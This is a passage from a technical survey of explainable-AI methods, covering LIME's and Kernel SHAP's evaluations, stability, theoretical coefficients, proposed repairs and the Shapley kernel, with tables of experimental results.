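To simulate a user deciding whether to trust a prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of all words as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same after they deleted those words from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy words from the weighted sum and trusted the prediction if the surrogate's output did not change.

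The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over 100 runs, first for book reviews and then for DVD reviews. F1 is high only if the user trusts most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the untrustworthy ones. The explanation vectors come from a Parzen window approximation of each classifier.

| Classifier | LIME | Explanation vectors | Greedy removal | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
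| Logistic regression | 96.6 / 96.6 | 84.0 / 87.0 | 53.7 / 52.4 | 14.6 / 14.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.5 / 91.8 | 87.6 / 81.7 | 47.4 / 58.1 | 14.8 / 14.3 |
| Random forest | 96.2 / 96.1 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 45.0 / 46.6 | 14.7 / 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 96.7 / 95.6 | 92.3 / 87.3 | 53.3 / 55.1 | 14.7 / 14.4 |

LIME had the highest score in every case, and its lead over explanation vectors ranged from 1.9 points on the random forests to 12.6 on one of the logistic regressions. Its lead over the other two baselines, greedy removal and random selection, is partly a result of the experiment's rules. Those methods list words without coefficients, so the simulated user rejected a prediction if any listed word was untrustworthy. A quarter of the words were untrustworthy, and ten randomly chosen words avoid all of them only about 6% of the time, so a user with random explanations rejects almost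 every prediction.

The experiment tests fidelity, or whether LIME's weighted sum correctly predicts how the classifier's output changes when certain words are removed. LIME fits that sum to reviews that also have words deleted. The experiment does not show how a person would decide which words to distrust.

The other simulation was a choice between two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one category and 20% in the other, so it looked informative, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They trained forests of 30 trees until they had a pair whose test accuracies differed by at least 5% but whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other, too close to show which forest was better.

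The simulated user read a few explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial word in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Across 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than greedy removal did. Submodular pick improved LIME's results most when the user read only a few explanations. But this user recognised every artificial word, which a real user could not be expected to do.

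### Choosing and repairing a newsgroup classifier

The first two human experiments used messages from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism. The message headers contain words that predict the category but have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained one support vector machine on the original messages and another on a version from which they had removed many such words by hand. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the classifiers worked on text from another source.

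| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test set. Crowd workers saw six messages with explanations from both classifiers side by side, six words per explanation, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or greedy removal, and the messages were chosen by submodular pick or at random, with 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four combinations, but they did better with LIME than with greedy removal, and much better with submodular pick than with random selection.

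The experiment had no group that saw the messages without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues partly make up for this by citing an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem. Greedy removal also succeeded, which suggests that a list of influential words is enough to expose a classifier that relies on "Posting". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether LIME's coefficients are accurate.

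In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers give the same answers on five images, so participants have to rely on the explanations, which come from LIME, SHAP or another method. The researchers selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, which makes success even easier than in the earlier test. A correct choice shows that the participant understood the explanations, but not that better classifiers usually have more reasonable ones.

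In their next experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the worse newsgroup classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. A third round turned the resulting 50 classifiers into 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a sequence of three took just under 11 minutes. The workers in each sequence removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection.

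Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with submodular pick. The workers had never seen those pages and were not experts in machine learning. This is the most convincing of the human experiments because it measured how well the repaired classifiers worked on new data, not anyone's opinion of the explanations. However, both groups of workers used LIME, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well with greedy removal or with a plain list of the classifier's most common words.

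### Huskies and wolves

In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

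The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

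| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 27 students noticed the snow only in the second round, which is a large change. But they had also seen the photographs twice by then, and answering the same questions again may have prompted them to look for a flaw. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without explanations or with irrelevant patches highlighted.

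*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger study that included both of these controls. Its 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions with explanations, with no explanations, or with highlights that carried no information about the classifier. The uninformative highlights made people worse at predicting the classifier than no highlights at all. People evidently use whatever is highlighted, so a change in their answers doesn't show that the highlights are right.

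In the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues knew the highlights were right because they had planted the flaw themselves. The result shows that LIME can reveal a flaw of this kind, where one visible part of the picture determines the prediction. It is not evidence that LIME is faithful to an ordinary classifier, which may rely on many features in combination and whose flaws nobody knows in advance. The experiment also included no good classifier, so it could not show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or simply make people more suspicious.

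### Predicting a classifier's answers

If an explanation helps someone understand a classifier, that person should be better at predicting its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The classifiers were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more than $50,000 a year or not. Hase and Bansal compared LIME, Anchors and three methods they had designed or adapted themselves.

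They used two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the classifier's answer, and predicted its answer for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

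The classifier was right on only half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by always giving the true answer. The explained examples in the forward test were also separate from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the surrogate's predicted probability, which nearly reveals the classifier's answer. For example, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a computer program predicted a classifier's answers from each input and its LIME explanation, and reached 100% accuracy after 100 training examples.

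On the income data, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71% (95% margin ±8.83, p = 0.014). On film reviews, accuracy with LIME rose by 0.99 points from about 63% (margin ±9.58), so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a moderate loss. The changes with Anchors, 5.01 points on the income data and 1.71 on film reviews, were not statistically significant.

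The result on the income data is encouraging but fragile, because it comes from 179 responses by a handful of students. It was also one of ten comparisons between methods and types of data, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require p < 0.005. Practice is a less likely explanation for the gain than chance, even though the same students answered before and after, because students who received explanations based on similar examples followed the same steps with the same data and gained only 1.68 points.

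One failure resembles what happens to the two-word filter under a narrow kernel. The classifier had classified a film review as positive, and LIME's five words all had coefficients smaller than 0.04, with an intercept of 0.91. A reader would conclude that no word mattered much. Hase and Bansal then replaced three of these words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the classifier's prediction became negative. After participants saw explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 responses predicted this change.

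Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. LIME had the highest average for both kinds of data, 5.36 for incomes and 4.78 for film reviews, although it barely helped students with the reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions by the students, but cautioned that their margins of error were too wide to rule out a link.

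### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) also planted flaws for people to find, but participants did much worse than in the husky experiment. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a set of income records and a model trained on them. Six had a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and can be read directly. The other five had SHAP explanations of a model built from many decision trees.

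The records contained several common errors. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the predicted income jump at 38. Although the researchers asked specifically about age and income, only 4 of the 11 participants expressed suspicion. Only one noticed that three categories of employer were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

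One SHAP user compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with the plot, and concluded "All's good!" The plot correctly described the model, which had learned that 38-year-olds earn more. The user mistook it for a description of the world, an error that even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have prevented. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had warned about this confusion between model-level and domain-level explanation.

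Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they did read the plots, but they were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low, and 14.2% were neutral.

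Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in the plots of single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants who used the additive model did better than those who used SHAP, although the two groups were looking at different models. Participants with more machine learning experience were more accurate and less willing to deploy the models.

Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal, Ribeiro and colleagues had more than 1,500 participants. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was incorrect. Other experiments have had better results, including one on stock prices, cited in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), in which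 explanations helped people judge whether a classifier's output was correct. However, that paper concludes that effects vary and can run counter to people's actual performance.

### Confidence without better decisions

The largest recent test of SHAP-style explanations found no improvement in decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, review cases of possible fraud, credit risk and similar problems. Over 3,735 reviews, participants always saw the model's score and sometimes also saw the four features with the largest Shapley values, calculated in one of eight ways that differed in their reference inputs.

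None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. Someone who is right 80% of the time without explanations would therefore be right between 75% and 83% of the time with them. The standard errors were about 0.2, so a real gain or loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

Three of the versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by a factor of about 1.5, even though people were not right more often. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it. But accuracy did not fall, so their result does not show that people followed wrong predictions more often.

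The explanations came from neural networks trained to produce fast approximations of Kernel SHAP. These approximations were least accurate for two of the three versions that raised confidence most. Participants had no way of knowing that, for those two, the network's top feature matched Kernel SHAP's in only 63% and 53% of cases on average.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much incorrect explanations reduce people's ability to predict a classifier's answers. They invented a classifier of line graphs so that they knew which part of each graph decided the answer. Instead of using LIME or SHAP, they highlighted a region that overlapped with that part by a chosen amount. Each of 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more.

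| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Agreed that they understood the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Explanations that were 70% correct were almost useless, yet two-fifths of the people who received them thought they understood the classifier. The difference in results between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct was too uncertain to interpret. Even completely correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 who received them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, and only 12 of those 23 could say what the classifier was detecting.

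### Opinions about explanations

Many studies of SHAP with professionals ask only for opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's reading of heartbeats, and nine would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The study did not measure whether the reports improved their diagnoses. Among 156 nurses whose shifts an AI system had scheduled, those who looked at SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.456). But *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* notes that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look, and that nobody tested whether the nurses understood what they saw.

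In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, some participants called SHAP plots uninformative or too difficult, and two thought they might be misleading. But one said that SHAP helped in understanding the model.

Users may also ask for things that do not help them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians compared SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations, which show what change would alter the prediction. Eight of those interviewed wanted a combination. Hase and Bansal had earlier tested a combination of LIME, Anchors and two other methods. Students rated it among the best, but it raised their accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points.

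## What LIME's coefficients measure and how stable they are

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so its coefficients are estimates. To interpret them, readers need to know what they estimate and how much they vary between runs. Damien Garreau, Ulrike von Luxburg and others have studied what they estimate by deriving the coefficients LIME would return with unlimited queries.

### Coefficients for tables of numbers

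Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, began with a model simple enough to read: a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Let s_j be the slope for feature j, the amount by which the output rises when that feature rises by one unit. In such a model the slope is also the partial derivative, the feature's entry in the gradient. Like the released software, their version of LIME divides each feature into ranges. As the number of perturbations grows, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches a fixed value, which simplifies to

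β_j = s_j × (m_in − m_out).

Here m_in is the average value of feature j among the perturbations in the same range as the instance, and m_out is its average among those outside that range. Both averages use the kernel's weights.

The coefficient is therefore proportional to the partial derivative, and a feature that has no effect on the model's output gets a coefficient of 0. But the multiplier in brackets differs from feature to feature. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features did not affect the output. LIME's coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. A user who compared their sizes would think the model was almost three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, although the two slopes are equally steep.

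In a later paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the released software for any classifier with bounded outputs. The coefficient is again a difference between two averages: the classifier's weighted average output when the feature is in the instance's range, minus its weighted average output when the feature is elsewhere. The two-word filter's coefficient of a/(1 + a), where a is the weight of a message with one word missing, also has this form. It is the average output with "prize", which is 1, minus the average without it, which is 1/(1 + a).

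For tabular data, LIME's coefficients are closer to IME contributions than to gradients. In a linear model, a feature's IME contribution is its slope multiplied by the difference between the instance's value and the average value. LIME does much the same, but with ranges of values instead of exact values. Both results depend on how the instance compares with other inputs, while the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

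### How a setting can hide a feature

If m_in and m_out are equal, the coefficient is 0 no matter how steep the slope is. In the experiment with 10x₁ − 10x₂, reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation, while x₁ kept a non-zero coefficient.

Suppose a lender's model adds one point to an applicant's score for every standard deviation of income. Incomes follow a normal distribution, and an applicant earns half a standard deviation more than average. With four ranges, this income falls in the range from 0 to 0.67 standard deviations above average. The formula gives income a coefficient of 0.13 at a kernel width of 1, zero at 0.69 and −0.11 at 0.5. At a width of 0.5, perturbations just above the range outweigh those below it, so m_out is larger than m_in. The explanation would show this income counting against the applicant, although higher incomes always raise the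 model's score.

These results come from a version of LIME whose kernel compares the actual values. The released software counts only how many features fall outside the instance's range, so every value outside the range gets the same weight. For a linear model, the kernel width then has no effect on the coefficients, but the number of ranges can still give a feature a coefficient of zero even though the model uses it. For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and its value for the instance is 1. With the default four ranges, the instance falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The average elsewhere is −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the instance falls between −2 and 2, both averages are 0, and so is the coefficient. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, changing from four ranges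 to five put every coefficient near zero.

For nonlinear classifiers, the kernel width matters in the released software too. In a model trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that all the coefficients approach zero as the width does, as happened with the two-word filter. They recommend wide kernels for this reason.

### Coefficients for words and image patches

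Many text classifiers represent a message by TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the message but rare in other texts. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that when a classifier computes a weighted sum of these scores, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the word's weight multiplied by its score. A word with a modest weight can therefore rank first in the explanation if the message repeats it often. They also proved that, for simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words the prediction depends on.

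*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) takes from that analysis a compact formula for a word's coefficient, which applies to any classifier when the text is long and the kernel is wide. The formula averages the classifier's output over the perturbations that keep the word, subtracts the mean of these averages across all the words, and multiplies by three. If a filter flags any message that contains "wire", it flags every perturbation that keeps "wire" and about two-thirds of those that keep any other given word. The coefficient of "wire" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and every other word correctly gets 0.

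Lopardo and colleagues applied the formula to a small neural network that uses attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight before combining the words. People often read these weights as an explanation. LIME's coefficients were more informative because they also reflect what the network does with a word afterwards. If a later layer cancels the word's effect, its coefficient is close to zero even when its attention weight is high. But the coefficient also depends on the placeholder that replaces removed words, so a word that affects the network about as much as the placeholder does also gets a coefficient near zero.

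For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that a patch's coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The two are equal for a linear model if the reference image for the integrated gradients is the one in which LIME has replaced every patch.

### A version of LIME that averages gradients

The connection to gradients is exact for C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME described in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021). C-LIME works on numerical features without dividing them into ranges. It perturbs the instance with Gaussian noise, weights all the perturbations equally, and fits an ordinary linear model.

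Agarwal and colleagues compared C-LIME with SmoothGrad, a method that computes the classifier's gradient at many noisy copies of the instance and averages the results. C-LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. They proved that the two methods converge to the same explanation if both use the same noise. The proof relies on Stein's lemma, which says that for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average slope for a feature equals the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ².

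The equivalence also guarantees stability. If the length of the classifier's gradient never exceeds M, moving the instance by a distance r changes the limiting explanation by at most Mr/(2σ). C-LIME is stable because it averages over a neighbourhood, so the guarantee weakens as the neighbourhood shrinks. With M = 1, a move of 0.1 changes the explanation by at most 0.05 if σ is 1 and at most 0.5 if σ is 0.1.

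None of this applies directly to the released software, which by default uses ranges and does not centre its samples on the instance. The equivalence also requires a smooth output. A random forest's output is flat except where it jumps, so every gradient that SmoothGrad samples would be zero, while C-LIME would still detect the jumps.

### How local is LIME for tables?

For tabular data, LIME's software samples around the training data rather than the instance, so only the sample weights can make an explanation local. But Laugel and colleagues note that the default kernel width, 0.75√d, grows with the number of features d. As a result, a typical perturbation, which differs from the instance on three-quarters of the features, has a weight of about 0.51 whether there are four features or 400.

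Laugel and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data with two features, whose two categories form interlocking crescents. They used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions at three widely separated points. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but the three surrogates had boundaries with similar slopes, which followed the overall layout of the data. The surrogates matched the forest less well close to each point than over a larger area.

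Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, also argue that the default is too wide to be local, since it exceeds 1 with two or more features. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory because narrow kernels make coefficients vanish or change sign. Both concerns are justified, because as long as LIME samples from the whole data set, a wide kernel produces an explanation of the whole data set and a narrow one discards most of the queries. Several of the repairs described below avoid this choice by drawing the samples elsewhere.

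### Three kinds of instability

LIME's explanation of a prediction can change with a new random seed, a slightly different instance, or a different setting. Making more queries reduces only the variation caused by the random seed.

In an experiment in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), LIME coloured the patches of the same image differently each time it ran. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes most such differences to LIME's random sampling. Quadrupling the number of queries roughly halves these differences.

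Garreau and his colleagues proved how many queries are enough to guarantee that the coefficients are close to their limits, but these numbers are far too large to be practical. For a table with ten features and the default settings, their formula gives more than 10²⁰ queries to bring the coefficients within 0.1 of their limits with 95% confidence. The corresponding formula for text contains a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. LIME converges much faster in practice. In tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the default 5,000 queries gave coefficients close to the predicted limits.

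A small change to the instance can alter LIME's explanation even with unlimited queries to the classifier. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared explanations of neighbouring points in artificial data with two features. LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably within small neighbourhoods for a neural network. Some variation is legitimate, because a network can behave differently at two nearby points.

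The ranges that LIME's software for tabular data uses add variation unrelated to the classifier. Two instances that share a range on every feature have the same limiting explanation, even if the classifier gives them different outputs. Explanations can also reverse between two almost identical instances on either side of a range boundary. In the example with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, moving the instance from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the coefficient from −3.33 to 3.33 times the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may account for the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

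*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists changes to the model as another test of robustness. LIME for tables does well on this test because each limiting coefficient is a difference between two averages, so a change of at most 0.01 in the classifier's outputs can change a coefficient by at most 0.02.

Changing the settings can have much larger effects, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found for the choice of perturbations. The study explained 250 predictions that random forests made from census data with six features. It used LIME's fitting procedure with the ranges turned off and varied only the source of the 1,500 perturbations. The baseline drew complete records from the 150 training records most similar to the instance. The table shows how often the feature with the largest coefficient differed from the baseline's, and how closely the surrogates matched the forest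 on the 50 held-out records most similar to the instance.

| Source of the perturbations | Different top feature | Mean squared error on similar records |
|---|---|---|
| Similar real records (baseline) | | 0.0064 |
| The same, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| The same, with each feature shuffled separately | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Drawing a new sample changed the top feature in one in 12 explanations. Shuffling the features, which breaks the links between them, changed it in one in five, yet the surrogates fitted the forest almost equally well. Two explanations can therefore have different top features but the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot always be used to choose between them. Using LIME's own sampling changed the top feature in nine out of ten explanations, and the surrogates fitted the forest less well. LIME's sampling differs from the baseline in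 several ways, including how widely it spreads the samples, and the experiment does not show which difference was responsible.

### When a small average error is misleading

Another experiment in the same study shows how an average can hide errors close to the instance. The classifier was a neural network trained on the two crescents, and the 50 inputs to explain lay near its boundary, with probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. The surrogates were logistic regressions fitted to perturbations spread around each input.

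| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's error near the explained input was twice its overall error, but so few test points lay there that it hardly affected the average. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average. An error of that size would turn a network probability of 0.5 into about 0.31 or 0.69. These inputs were deliberately difficult because they lay near the classifier's boundary, where its output changes fastest, but borderline cases are often the ones that people want explained.

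As with the two-word filter, LIME's weighted sum can return values outside the range 0 to 1. In the census experiment, 18.08% of the surrogates' outputs on similar records fell outside this range with LIME's own sampling, compared with 3.55% for the baseline. At the explained input, the average absolute error was 0.089 with LIME's sampling and 0.043 with the baseline. Clipping the outputs to this range would remove the impossible probabilities but would not change the coefficients shown to the user.

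### Attempts to repair LIME

Early attempts to make LIME more stable focused on the variation caused by random sampling. BayLIME (2020) combines the sampled outputs with prior knowledge about which features matter, which makes repeated explanations more consistent but can bias them if that knowledge is wrong. Another approach avoids random sampling by using only training examples near the instance. *OptiLIME* notes that the resulting explanations are stable but may approximate the classifier badly where there are few examples.

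LIME may use most of its queries on distant perturbations, to which a narrow kernel then gives almost no weight. GLIME (2023) builds the kernel's weights into the sampling, so it draws more samples where the weights are high. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) say that GLIME converges better, but object that samples close to the instance may all lie on the same side of the classifier's boundary.

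Their own method, ABLE, starts from points near the instance. It changes each point slightly until the classifier's decision flips, then changes the new point until the decision flips back. ABLE fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Across 18 combinations of data set and neural network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16, and its stability was the best or tied for the best in 12. However, some of the techniques it can use to flip a decision require the classifier's gradients, so those versions need more than query access.

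Shrestha and colleagues changed both the sampling and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws perturbations from a ball centred on the instance. It fits a piecewise linear surrogate whose slopes can change at chosen values, so a feature's effect can be steep in one part of the ball and flat in another. They tested it on five data sets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. Its root mean squared error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement came from changing the sampling.

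The test points came from the same kind of ball, which favours the two methods that sample there. The test is still fair for anyone who wants a local explanation, and LIME sometimes did very badly on it. On breast cancer data with a neural network and the default width, LIME's error was 0.985, whereas a surrogate that always output 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. Errors were much smaller at narrow widths. For a neural network trained on wine data, LIME's error fell from 0.499 at the default width to 0.064 at a width of 0.1. But a small error under a narrow kernel can come from a surrogate that explains nothing, as with the two-word filter.

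*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible surrogate, a neural decision tree. The method starts with an ordinary decision tree, then softens its yes-or-no tests into gradual transitions and adjusts them to match the classifier's outputs. When the classifier was a neural network with four hidden layers, the new surrogate had a higher R² than a linear one on seven of eight data sets. On California house prices, R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960, but an ordinary decision tree reached 0.890, so most of the gain did not depend on the softened tests. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where R² fell from 0.865 to 0.713.

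The extra flexibility can also make explanations less repeatable. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input fell from 0.980 with a linear surrogate to 0.816, on a scale where 1 means the coefficients keep the same proportions. The paper argues that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only someone who ran the method many times and could tell which explanation was the most faithful.

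## Kernel SHAP: LIME's regression with Shapley weights

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, and a different width can shrink a coefficient to zero or reverse its sign. Lundberg and Lee wanted to replace trial and error with a principle, so they listed properties that an explanation should have and worked out which weights make LIME's regression give an explanation with those properties. With these weights, the regression returns Shapley values, which IME also uses to divide a prediction among features. They called these values SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and the regression Kernel SHAP.

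### One family of explanations

Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and IME, produce explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here M is the number of components, and z′ᵢ is 1 if component i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φᵢ is that component's contribution, and φ₀ is the baseline, the output when every component is absent. Lundberg and Lee wanted the contributions to have three properties:

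- Local accuracy: the baseline and the contributions add up to the classifier's output for the instance.
- Missingness: a component that is absent from the instance has a contribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a component adds at least as much as before, whichever other components are present, its contribution does not fall.

LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. Its surrogate for the two-word filter gave the message 1.25 instead of 1 when all perturbations of the message had equal weight.

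According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem adapts a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, who also required symmetry, the axiom that interchangeable components get equal contributions. Lundberg and Lee thought that consistency implied symmetry, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave a counterexample. Suppose a model outputs 3 with both components, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither. Removing the first component lowers the output from 3 to 1, and then removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0, so a rule that always uses this order gives them contributions of 2 and 1. This rule has all three properties but gives interchangeable components unequal contributions.

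Adding a suitably worded symmetry condition repairs the theorem. Lundberg and Lee had listed symmetry as an assumption a year earlier in their workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. The mistake does not affect Kernel SHAP's results, because Shapley values are symmetric.

### The Shapley kernel

Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's squared error, drops the penalty on complexity, and gives each perturbation the weight

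π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)),

where |z′| is the number of components present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many out of M. With ten components, a perturbation that keeps only one has a weight of 1/10, and so does a perturbation that lacks only one. A perturbation that keeps five has a weight of 1/700. LIME's kernel favours perturbations that resemble the instance, but this one gives a nearly empty perturbation as much weight as a nearly complete one. It is therefore not a measure of closeness to the instance.

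The formula gives infinite weight to the complete instance and to the perturbation with no features present. The surrogate must therefore match the classifier's output exactly in both cases, which is how Kernel SHAP achieves local accuracy.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the procedure in more detail than the original paper:

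1. Draw sets of features at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel's weights.
2. For each set, keep the instance's values for the features in it and take the other values from reference inputs, such as training records. Query the classifier on these combinations and average the outputs.
3. Fit the weighted sum to the averages by least squares, with the baseline fixed at the average output for the reference inputs and the total fixed at the instance's output. The drawn sets all count equally here, because the kernel has already determined how often each one appears.

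With only a few features, Kernel SHAP can use every subset of them instead of a sample, and the regression then returns the exact Shapley values for the chosen reference inputs.

### The two-word filter and its reference inputs

Suppose Kernel SHAP explains the message (1,1) with the empty message as the only reference input. The baseline is 0, so the two contributions must add up to 1. Each one-word message has a weight of 1/2, and the filter flags both, so the regression minimises

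½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1.

The solution is 1/2 for each word. The surrogate matches the filter on the full message and the empty one, but it gives 1/2 for a message with one word, where the filter outputs 1.

Other reference inputs give other contributions:

| Reference inputs | Baseline | Contribution of each word |
|---|---|---|
| The empty message | 0 | 1/2 |
| All four messages | 3/4 | 1/8 |
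| A message with only "wire" | 1 | 0 |

With several reference inputs, each feature's contribution is the average of its contributions against each reference input separately. The filter flags three of the four messages, including (1,1), so comparing (1,1) with any of those three shows no change in output and gives contributions of 0. The average of 1/2, 0, 0 and 0 is 1/8, which is also IME's result.

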